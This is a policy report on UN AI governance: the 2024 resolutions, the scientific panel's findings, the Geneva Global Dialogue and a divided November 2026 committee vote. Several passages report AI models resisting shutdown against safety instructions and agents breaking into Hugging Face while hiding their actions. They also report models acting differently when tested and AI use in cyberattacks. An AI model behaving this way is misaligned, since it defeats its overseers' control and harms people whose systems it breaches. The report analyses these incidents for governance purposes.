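The 193 governments agreed on these texts partly because the texts committed them to little that was definite. "Human-centric" and "inclusive" can describe almost any system, and states that disagree about censorship can all endorse "information integrity".

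Much of resolution 78/265 is fairly specific. An official could act on it by setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents or requiring tests before deployment. The drafters won agreement on these measures by making them optional rather than vague.

Leaving out military AI probably mattered more than either. When the Assembly took up a resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, it had to vote. But vague wording on a civilian subject does not guarantee agreement. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that an Assembly committee split 79 to 57 in November 2026 over a Russian draft on AI governance that also excluded military uses. A text's sponsor and timing seem to matter at least as much as its wording.

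Defenders of consensus texts reply that shared wording is useful in its own right. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, call the resolution on the panel and dialogue a "timely and substantive step" when consensus is hard to reach. Later negotiators can build on agreed language without reopening old arguments. Such language may help small countries most, since a ministry with two people working on AI can quote a UN text to a company or a donor and point out that its own government adopted it.

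There is good evidence that later texts reuse wording from the American resolution of 2024. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that Russia's 2026 draft included a sentence requiring respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. That sentence closely matches one in the American resolution, yet the United States objected to the draft.

Negotiators also copy exclusions from one text to the next. In June 2025, a draft UN resolution on the panel and dialogue repeated China's clause on non-military AI almost word for word (UN, 2025). The next draft, in July, applied the clause to the activities of the two new bodies as well as to the resolution itself (UN, 2025). A limit that China's diplomats wrote for a text about training and equipment thus became a limit on what a scientific panel could study. Because the civilian and military versions of AI are often the same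 model, that is a lot to give up to save some negotiating time.

### Traces in national policy

In September 2024 China published an action plan on AI capacity-building that offered training and cooperation to developing countries, and presented it as a way of implementing resolution 78/311. The plan is the clearest example of a national document citing one of the resolutions, but China had sponsored and drafted that resolution itself.

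In the American case, domestic policy influenced the UN resolution. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in its title five months before the Assembly adopted the phrase. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the resolution did not prevent him from doing so. The revocation removed the main domestic policy behind a text that the United States had persuaded the other member states to accept.

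The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, eight days before the Assembly adopted its March resolution, so that resolution cannot have shaped the Act. National AI laws that cite either resolution as their reason are hard to find. But a resolution could have influenced policy without being cited. In resolution 78/311 the Assembly encouraged developing countries to use UN help when preparing AI strategies, and a government that did so might never mention the resolution. Showing that the resolution mattered would require early drafts of the strategy or the recollections of the officials who wrote it.

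Diplomats talk about AI more than they did. The Assembly's president counted 128 delegations that raised it in the general debate of September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). The resolutions may not have contributed much to this increase, since ChatGPT came out between the two debates and the summer's break-ins were still recent.

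### The four questions

1. **What did the forum produce?** The Assembly produced two resolutions and a compact, and the compact led to a scientific panel and a regular dialogue.
2. **Whom does it bind?** No state. The UN's own staff do have to carry out what the Assembly asked of them, such as writing reports and supporting the panel.
3. **Which national law or institution can be traced to it?** China's action plan cites resolution 78/311. No national AI law is known to rest on either resolution or on the Compact.
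4. **Would the state have acted anyway?** The United States and the European Union had already acted. China probably would have, since it had called for more help for developing countries in its own AI governance initiative of October 2023. The answer is least certain for countries that had no AI policy in 2024, where UN advice had the most room to make a difference.

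## The UN's scientific panel on AI

The most tangible result of the Global Digital Compact so far is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who review research on AI for governments. Many governments have no staff who can examine a frontier model. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and a brief on the Hugging Face break-in that September. The General Assembly wants the panel to explain the evidence and leave the decisions to states.

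### Forty experts who may not give advice

Under resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, the panel writes one report a year, plus shorter "thematic briefs" when its members see a need. The members summarise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI rather than run experiments, and their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

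So the panel's members may write that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, but they should not tell governments to require independent tests. However, in a passage on chatbots in their July report, they wrote that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to build safer systems, which is effectively a recommendation.

Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. The UN General Assembly allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and barred UN employees. It also required candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality.

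An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the panel's *FAQ*. Guterres recommended 19 women and 21 men. The United States, China and Germany each have two members, and 34 other countries have one member each.

In March 2026 the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The previous September, both had backed the Red Lines campaign, which asked governments to prohibit some kinds of AI. The panel is not allowed to propose prohibitions, but Bengio still makes such proposals in his own name. He also told the Security Council that governments should license frontier AI, which goes further than the panel's reports are supposed to go.

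### The American objection

The Assembly had to approve Guterres's list, and in February 2026 the US delegate asked for a recorded vote. The list passed by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained and 72 members did not vote. The Republic, a US newspaper, reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

The US delegate called the panel and the new Global Dialogue on AI Governance "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

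The charge is odd, since the panel cannot regulate anything and the United States had let the resolution creating it pass without a vote six months earlier. But the American worry has some basis, because an official account of the facts can be used to argue for rules. When the panel's report came out, Guterres gave governments advice that the panel's members could not have written themselves, telling them "do not wait", as UN News reported in *‘The science is here’*.

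Ukraine abstained because of the panel's Russian member, who, according to Ukraine's delegate, had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a state-owned bank. China's delegate wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The British delegate asked members to agree on rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, and then to publish them.

### What the panel found

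The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in Madrid and more than 60 online meetings. The report aims for balance, which the members define as judging data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026) quotes their view that AI is "neither inherently good nor bad".

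They estimate that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. Some of their figures on benefits and harms sit uncomfortably side by side:

| Field | Benefit | Harm or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Health | AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes | A machine translation in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, changed "intravenous antibiotics" to "intravenous insecticides" |
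| Work | AI cut the labour of screening scientific papers by about 60 per cent in some settings | Employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by about 15 per cent relative to others |
| Images | Radiologists have used AI to detect breast cancer earlier | People made sexual deepfakes of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries |
| Companionship | Chatbots can relieve loneliness in the short term about as well as human company | Studies of chatbots used for mental health found harmful responses in 9 per cent of interactions |

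The panel also cites Danish data showing almost no effect of AI on jobs or wages, so the American decline may be partly due to American employers. The Indian screening programme prevented blindness because a network of clinics was already there to treat the patients it identified. The panel repeatedly found that AI helped most where people had a well-defined task, good data and an institution ready to act on the result.

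Many of the best-documented benefits of AI come from systems built for one task. A program that reads eye scans has little criminal use, but a general-purpose model can write fraudulent emails as easily as letters for a clinic.

The way an AI program is designed can also cause harm, even without a malicious user. The panel describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the exercises than students without AI, and those who used a tutoring version that gave hints did 127 per cent better. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse. The tutoring version largely avoided this by making students work through the steps.

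The panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Elsewhere in the report, its members wrote that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, agrees, but objects that the definition leaves out the people who make those decisions, and expects policies based on the report to leave them out too. That could happen if legislators copied only the definition. But a law can define AI without mentioning developers and still give them duties in another clause, as the European Union's AI Act does.

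### The evidence dilemma

Good rules for AI depend on evidence, but a government that waits for firm findings may miss its chance to act. The panel calls this the "evidence dilemma". The idea also appears in the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that Bengio chairs.

Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and government experts mostly see the test results that those companies choose to share. The tests are also becoming less informative. A model may have memorised the answers during training, or score so close to full marks that a better model would get much the same score. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and may then behave better or perform worse than they otherwise would.

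The panel's own report soon illustrated the problem. On 1 July the panel described models that broke safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down. Later that month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The panel responded on 21 September with a thematic brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*.

In the brief, the panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said three conditions had combined in the incident: a misaligned goal (one that differs from what people wanted), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The simplest lesson was that someone had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety rules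 and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not take the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

That brief took about two months, which is fast for the UN but too slow to help anyone during the incident. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested that working groups report twice a year and publish preliminary drafts. More frequent reports would reduce the delay but would not give the panel access to information that companies keep private.

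The dilemma is a good argument for acting early against irreversible harms, but a weaker one for any particular law, since a government that acts on poor evidence may regulate the wrong thing. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before the Act became law in 2024, though the early proposal at least gave them a draft to amend.

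The panel discusses incident reports, monitoring after release, and deeper access for independent testers. These measures produce more evidence, so they are useful whatever that evidence shows. Evidence about remedies is also scarce. The members counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, and found that users rarely measure whether the instruments work.

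### Finding flaws for defenders and attackers

The panel's clearest example of dual use is the search for software flaws, which it says captures "the central dual-use tension" in computer security.

In April 2026, AI developers, technology companies and financial institutions began using unreleased models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in widely used software. Within weeks they had found many that people had missed for years. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

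The effect on repairs was large. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. The panel calls this a surge of 1,000 per cent, but its figures imply at least 1,300. A count of bugs does not show how many an attacker could have used, and some were probably minor. But someone with a similar model could have found the flaws before Mozilla did.

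Attackers have an advantage because a defender has to find a flaw, write a patch and get millions of people to install it, while an attacker may need only one computer that nobody has updated. The patch can also help attackers find the flaw. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year. Defenders need to reproduce flaws to check patches, but attackers could use the same skill against people who are slow to install them.

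Defenders also have some advantages, because they know their systems and one repair protects everyone who installs it. In this case they also got the models first, because the developers limited access to selected organisations. A hospital outside that group benefits when Mozilla repairs Firefox, but it cannot use the models to check the software that runs its own scanners. The panel noted that technology developers have a decisive role in such choices.

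The panel's examples mostly concern individual flaws, but by December 2026 AI models could compromise a simulated company network without human help. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, reported this on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

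The test was easier than a real attack because the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, breaking into a whole network takes many steps in a workable order. A model that can do this for the price of a hotel room could help small companies test their defences, but also help many more people attack them.

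### Open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off users. The panel judges that such a company has the "maximum" ability to limit misuse, though even this is "currently insufficient". A developer that publishes a model's weights, its trained parameters, has "almost none", and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

People also benefit from this loss of control. Developers in poorer countries have adapted open-weight models to predict crop yields and interpret medical images. A ministry can run such a model on its own computers and keep sensitive records in the country, without worrying that a foreign company will withdraw it.

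That worry became less theoretical in June 2026, when a US export-control order forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) describe the episode in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, a critique of the panel. The US government could not have disabled a model that users had already downloaded, and for the same reason no government can switch off a downloaded model that someone is using for fraud.

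The panel gives examples of misuse. Offenders can train open models on child sexual abuse material, and people can adapt even small open models to be as persuasive as frontier ones. In the research it cites, adjusting a model after its main training made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

Nobody can recall a model once it is published, so the last good opportunity to test it is before publication. The panel notes that researchers want such tests and suggests that the UN could help coordinate common standards. Testing would not be conclusive, because testers can miss an ability or a user can add one later. Standards would also have to cover developers in many countries, since one release makes a model available everywhere. The panel lists open-weight projects in the United States, China, France, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea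 and the United Arab Emirates.

The panel does not set a level of capability above which publishing a model's weights becomes too dangerous. Doing so would probably count as prescribing policy, and governments would disagree about where to set it, because a country with its own frontier AI companies needs open-weight models less than one that would otherwise have to rent its AI from abroad.

### What the mandate leaves out

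The Assembly limited the panel to the non-military domain, so its members do not assess military AI or autonomous weapons. They concluded that they must also leave out the misuse of chemical and biological technologies "to the extent that they concern military domain".

The panel can study what a terrorist might learn from a chatbot, but it listed this among the subjects on which it could not draw confident conclusions. It wrote that studies show AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but that the size of the risk is poorly understood. If a government weapons laboratory asks the same chatbot the same questions, the subject belongs to the military domain and to the bodies that oversee the weapons treaties.

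The mandate separates civilian from military uses, which is the narrow meaning of dual-use, but the risks arise from dual-use in the broad sense. A criminal gang and a military cyber unit could both find the same flaw in a hospital's software. The panel can assess the gang's chances of finding it but not the unit's, although the unit probably has more money and better models. Governments that rely on the panel to understand AI will need another source of information on its military uses, and those with weak intelligence services may not have one.

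### How it compares with the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also assesses other people's research, but governments are much more involved in its work. They help choose its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. Each assessment cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year, and neither governments nor the UN approves its findings.

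Line-by-line approval lets governments weaken sentences they dislike, but it also makes the text harder for them to disown, because their own delegates agreed to it. The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, fed into negotiations that produced the UN climate convention two years later. Without line-by-line approval, the AI panel can publish faster and more bluntly, but a government that dislikes a finding can say it never accepted it.

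States argued over this balance in 2025. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from technology companies, yet by Oweke's count four of its members work mainly for large US technology firms. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* names two of them, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft.

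Excluding such people would remove one conflict of interest but also much expertise, since companies build most of the leading models. The usual compromise is to publish members' interests and let them withdraw from some decisions. Tucker and colleagues found no public declarations of the members' individual interests. The IPCC also keeps its disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

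The panel's funding raises similar questions. The Assembly told the UN Secretariat to support the panel "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary contributions. The listed donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with wealth from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture, but object that the panel did not publish the amounts or conditions. Ahmed (2026) went further in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reporting close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies the panel assessed.

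The panel also depends on evidence from companies. Its main sources for the cyber example are an Anthropic announcement about its own model and an article by Mozilla engineers who had used the model. Tucker and colleagues criticize the report more generally because the panel's members warn against relying on developers to assess themselves, but then rely on developers' evidence without explaining how they corrected for it. Outsiders can at least check Mozilla's repairs, which are public.

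Readers cannot tell where the members disagreed. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The IPCC attaches levels of confidence to its findings, which helps governments distinguish settled findings from reasonable guesses. The AI panel could do the same without giving governments any control over its text.

There is little sign so far that politics or donors have softened the panel's findings. The panel's announcement of its September brief said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a conclusion probably unwelcome to OpenAI and the US government. Governments cannot delete paragraphs from the panel's publications, so political pressure is more likely to come through its mandate and budget. Governments can campaign for a narrower mandate, and donors can stop paying. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel when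 it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027.

### The four questions

1. **What did the forum produce?** The panel produced a preliminary report and a brief on the Hugging Face incident. Its next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027.
2. **Whom does it bind?** No one. Unlike the General Assembly, the panel is not even supposed to make recommendations to states.
3. **Which national law or institution can be traced to it?** None is known, and the members have been in office for only ten months. The leaders' call for an international AI institution came out on the same day as the September brief, so the brief is unlikely to have prompted it.
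4. **Would the state have acted anyway?** Britain would have, since it was testing frontier models before the panel existed. The panel is more likely to make a difference in a country with no testers of its own, and a good sign would be a minister there citing its findings to explain a new rule.

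## The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the vote that followed

The General Assembly set up the scientific panel to describe the evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss what to do about it. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and governments did not negotiate a text there. That November, they split 79 to 57 in an Assembly committee vote on the UN's role in AI.

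### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue, held under resolution 79/325, brings governments together with companies, academics and campaigners to discuss international cooperation and share what they have learned about governing AI. The United Nations presents the Dialogue as the first forum on AI in which every country can take part. The Assembly gave it no power to make decisions and limited it, like the panel, to civilian AI.

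The organisers grouped the agenda into four themes:

- the opportunities of AI and its social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- the gaps between countries in access, skills and computing power
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including how well national rules fit together
- human rights, transparency and human oversight

More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists over 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations, with more than 60 ministers. The higher figure may include people who registered but did not come, since the UN's technology envoy cited more than 4,000 registrations at the opening. On either count, the meeting included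 many of the 118 countries left out of the main AI initiatives outside the UN.

Most ministers had three minutes to speak, and speakers for groups of states had five, after which the microphone switched off. The delegate for the Group of 77 and China (G77), a bloc of 134 developing countries, ran out of time during the last of four requests.

The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September (Center on International Cooperation, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, 2026). The summary is the co-chairs' own account and does not commit any government. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists the four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging: that AI is promising if governments weigh its risks and build capacity; that poorer countries need sustained investment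 to benefit from it; that human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system; and that nobody can govern AI alone, so the UN is a good place to work on it together. The first three are hard to disagree with, but the United States would dispute the last.

### What governments hoped for and feared

Guterres first warned the meeting about AI's speed, the concentration of power behind it and its ability to make lies persuasive. He then said AI could spread expertise that too few people had held, in too few places and at too high a price. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the first morning, records his examples of a cancer scan read within minutes in a rural clinic and a small farmer with the same forecasts as a large agribusiness. Eleven weeks later, France told the Security Council that the same spread of expertise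 was a security risk. A model that explains infectious disease to a nurse in a village without a doctor could give the same explanation to someone planning harm, because it cannot reliably verify who is asking.

Few governments discussed that problem. Most speakers gave AI credit for better health care, schools and farming, but they differed a good deal in what they feared:

| Speaker | Hoped for | Feared |
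|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Better health care, education and farming | Inequality, dependency and disinformation |
| Estonia | Doctors with more time for patients, and less bureaucracy | Misuse, manipulation and cyberattacks |
| Georgia | Cures for incurable diseases | A "digital tyranny" over nations and individuals |
| Kenya | Wider opportunity and prosperity | Bearing harms from technology that Africans did not shape |
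| Spain | New vaccines and progress against climate change | Cyber, biological and democratic risks |

Of the 29 government speakers that morning, only Spain's minister mentioned biological risks. Many of the others worried most about being left out of AI's beneficial uses. Libya's leader said Africa had fewer than 2 per cent of the world's data centres, and Costa Rica's minister said Latin America and the Caribbean had attracted 1 per cent of global investment in AI. Dual use is a different problem for these governments than for a country with its own frontier laboratories, because limits on who may use a powerful model can look like one more way of keeping it from them.

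Speakers also discussed military AI, although the agenda was limited to civilian uses. Guterres acknowledged the limit but said that "AI does not respect that line", because the same models and chips were already on the battlefield. Luxembourg's prime minister called for binding international rules on military AI wherever voluntary principles fall short. Because of the limit, the organisers had no session in which others could respond to these remarks.

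### Washington and Beijing

No American was among the 29 speakers. The list continued the next afternoon, and it is unclear who, if anyone, spoke for the United States. In February, when the Assembly voted on the scientific panel's members, the US delegate had called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, seemed to have this in mind in Geneva when she told anyone who doubted the UN's mandate to read the Charter, and quoted its passage on solving economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems together. That passage supports discussing civilian AI at the UN, though it does not settle whether the UN is good at leading such discussions.

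Less than two weeks before the Dialogue, on 25 and 26 June, the United States hosted a summit in Washington for Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement there in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Ten new partners joined Pax Silica, bringing the total to 24. One was El Salvador, whose ambassador was about to co-chair the Dialogue. Its vice president told the Geneva audience about both commitments, so small countries evidently did not feel they had to choose between them.

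China sent its minister of industry and information technology, who called the UN the primary channel for governing AI and made three proposals. All countries should have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or social system. Governments should support open-source AI, and the minister cited Chinese models as examples. States should also build common frameworks and standards by broad consensus. The speech was mainly about access to AI, and Chinese companies supply much of the AI that poorer countries would gain access to. On the dangers, the minister spoke only of "unforeseen risk and challenges" and recommended ethical reviews of technology.

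### Access and human rights

The G77 wanted permanent capacity-building programmes, funding arrangements that work, a Dialogue that leads to practical projects, and better coordination within the UN. EJIL: Talk! found that the group's written statement did not mention human rights, "dignity" or "freedom". The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for human-centric AI "grounded in international human rights law". The article concludes that jurisdictions disagree over a human rights approach to AI.

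Countries did not divide neatly over human rights. Uruguay's delegate delivered the G77 statement, which did not mention human rights, but Uruguay invoked human rights law when it spoke for itself. Japan, hardly an opponent of human rights, did not mention them in its national statement. Several members of the G77, including Qatar, Botswana and Guatemala, raised them in their own speeches. A statement for 134 governments can include only what all of them will accept, so the omission reflects the views of the least willing members more than those of the typical one.

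The choice of wording still matters in practice because human rights law protects people from their own governments as well as from criminals. Switzerland, speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes rights on the internet, warned of arbitrary surveillance. A camera network with facial recognition can be used to find a missing child or to follow a dissident home. A donor who thinks only about access will count the network as a success once it works, but a human rights approach also requires asking who will monitor the cameras.

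Rights language has its own weakness, because rich countries give up very little by endorsing it. A country without reliable electricity can endorse every principle in the European Union's statement and still have no significant AI to regulate. Guterres put private investment in AI infrastructure last year at almost half a trillion dollars and called public spending on AI capacity in developing countries a rounding error by comparison.

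Open models were popular with both camps. China, Lesotho, Uzbekistan and France all praised them as a way to widen access. None of the four mentioned the risks of publishing a model's weights, although earlier that morning the scientific panel had presented its report, which discusses those risks.

Skills in testing AI would serve both purposes, since a country that can examine a model can judge whether it is safe and whether to buy it. China and Zambia lead a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building at the UN, and in Geneva the group asked states to share risk assessment tools and data from safety tests. It also urged them not to impose "unilateral economic measures" contrary to international law, a phrase diplomats mostly use about sanctions. But participants still disagree about which priority comes first. Brookings reports that in the consultations before the meeting, governments put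 capacity-building first, while almost every other group put safety first.

### China's own organisation

Ten days after the Dialogue, China held its annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. At the conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed there the year before. The organization is to be based in Shanghai, at least provisionally. Chinese officials describe it as a place where countries can innovate together and get help building their own AI, rather than an exclusive club. China's planning agency also used the conference to publish an action plan covering eight areas of cooperation, including computing, open models and security.

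Experts at a meeting that Brookings convened the following week noted that few African countries and no Western ones had signed, and described the organisation as more for show than a source of clear commitments. They said China has helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. They also said that Chinese companies, under commercial pressure, were becoming more cautious about openness and starting to release models in stages. If this continues, the most useful part of what China offers other countries will depend on the business plans of a few firms.

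The low turnout from Africa is awkward for China, since the organisation's main appeal is help for developing countries. But 29 signatures is a reasonable start for a new body, and Pax Silica had only 24 partners at the time. The bigger question is how the organisation fits with China's support for the UN as the primary channel. Beijing can argue that the UN is for discussion and the new organisation is for projects. However, as founder and host, China has far more influence over the organisation's staff and agenda than it has at the UN as one of 193 members, and a small ministry may not have time for both.

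### Whether talking can change policy

The Center on International Cooperation sees universal membership as the Dialogue's main strength, because it provides a legitimacy that the Group of Seven and the OECD lack. The Center also sees universal membership as the main difficulty, because 193 countries rarely agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. Some experts at the Brookings meeting thought the Geneva meeting had given governments of the global South their first real opportunity to influence how the world governs AI.

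A forum can also change policy by spreading ideas. Officials who hear how Kenya or Estonia handles a problem may copy the solution without a treaty. Cambodia's minister asked for an arrangement in which regulators would tell each other about new AI capabilities and incidents. Shared vocabulary spreads this way too. According to participants in the Brookings discussion, Chinese AI law now uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk that appear in international reports on AI safety, although no country was obliged to adopt or cite those reports. This evidence is second-hand and concerns a different process, but it shows how such influence could work.

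The case against the Dialogue is that it offers governments very little to copy. Ministers had three minutes each to speak, and most listed achievements at home. Others at the Brookings meeting found the discussion abstract. EJIL: Talk! observed that participants often called for coordination but suggested almost nothing about where states could act if AI threatened peace or security. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face later that month, governments took the matter to the Security Council, which could meet at short notice.

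Campaigners also complained about the process. At an event organised with the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, investors and academics, several organisations said they had had no chance to engage and described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". According to the Global Network Initiative, participants at another of its events concluded that UN forums on AI do not show how outside contributions affect the result. This also makes the Dialogue's influence hard to measure, since telling whether the co-chairs' summary changed a law is even harder than telling whether a submission changed the summary.

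On balance, the Dialogue could plausibly influence countries that are still writing their first AI policies, but it has almost no way of influencing the United States. One speaker at the Brookings meeting thought the UN could best serve as the conductor of an orchestra, coordinating institutions that already exist. That would require those institutions to agree to follow the UN's lead.

### Plans for New York

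More is expected of the second session, which will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The new co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The result will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The Dialogue's future is also at stake, because the Assembly has provided for only one more session.

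*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposed that states negotiate a Global AI Governance Roadmap. Campaigners could then hold governments to agreed wording, which a summary by two ambassadors does not provide. But negotiation could take up most of the available time and might produce another text like the 2024 resolutions. De Mooij's later article makes more modest recommendations: using the scientific panel's work to choose the themes and guide the consultations, and building on coalitions that formed around the first session.

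Protecting children is the most promising of those themes. In Geneva, Guterres called for a pledge with three rules for any AI system that a child can reach. Companies would have to test it for child safety under independent oversight, keep it from producing sexual images of children, and make it connect a child in distress to a human. France was already gathering support for a similar effort through the Group of Seven. Governments can agree on this more easily than on most uses of AI because nobody defends the harmful use. Agreeing on tools that find software flaws is harder because security services want them for both defense and attack.

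Incident reporting would be a more ambitious choice. The Brookings participants doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models. The two governments have since reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. The co-chairs could invite other states to join a similar deal, though Washington would probably prefer to keep it outside the UN.

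The organisers could also publish how they choose speakers and what they do with written submissions, which campaigners have already asked them to explain. This would be an easy improvement that requires no agreement between governments.

### The November vote

In late November 2026, Russia put a draft resolution on AI governance to the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic development and includes all 193 member states. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The 13-point draft would endorse the UN as a place for states to discuss how civilian AI can help development, and it expresses support for the scientific panel and the Dialogue.

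The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN count reported by EconoTimes. Kommersant, reporting within hours of the vote, gave 42 abstentions.

The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy (apparently the coming review of the Compact) before governments had discussed the substance. Britain said the vote itself proved there was no consensus. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

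Russia replied that the draft did not duplicate any existing process. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the message was simply that AI is a technology for everyone and for good, and that the draft's supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations. He accused Western governments of using tricks to delay important decisions. Cuba argued that developing countries need a meaningful role in creating AI and setting the rules for it.

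The procedural complaint has some merit. The new co-chairs had been in office for less than six weeks and had been told to find common ground by consultation, which is harder after a resolution passes over 57 objections. Russia had also told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI should proceed by consensus. Still, it is strange that European governments opposed a draft that mostly endorses existing UN bodies. Many of them had voted for the panel's members in February, when only two states voted against. They were therefore probably objecting to this text and its sponsors more than to the UN's work on AI.

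The developing countries did not vote as a bloc either. At least 58 of the G77's 134 members did not back the draft, because three of the votes for it came from Russia, Belarus and Mexico, which are outside the group. Mexico also asked everyone to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the New York session. It had made the case for capacity-building in Geneva four months earlier, and evidently wanted funding more than another statement of support.

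The size of the opposition stands out because the Assembly had adopted both AI resolutions of 2024 and the one creating the Dialogue without a vote. Holding a recorded vote was not unusual, since the committee voted on 12 of the 13 texts it approved in that session, including one on sand and dust storms, which passed by 179 votes to 3.

The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December, but no vote there had been reported by 5 December. The result will probably be similar, because the same states vote in both bodies.

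### The four questions

1. **What did the forum produce?** The Dialogue produced a two-day meeting and a summary by its co-chairs. The Second Committee produced a draft resolution for the full Assembly.
2. **Whom does it bind?** No state. If the Assembly adopts the Russian draft, it will still be a recommendation to governments.
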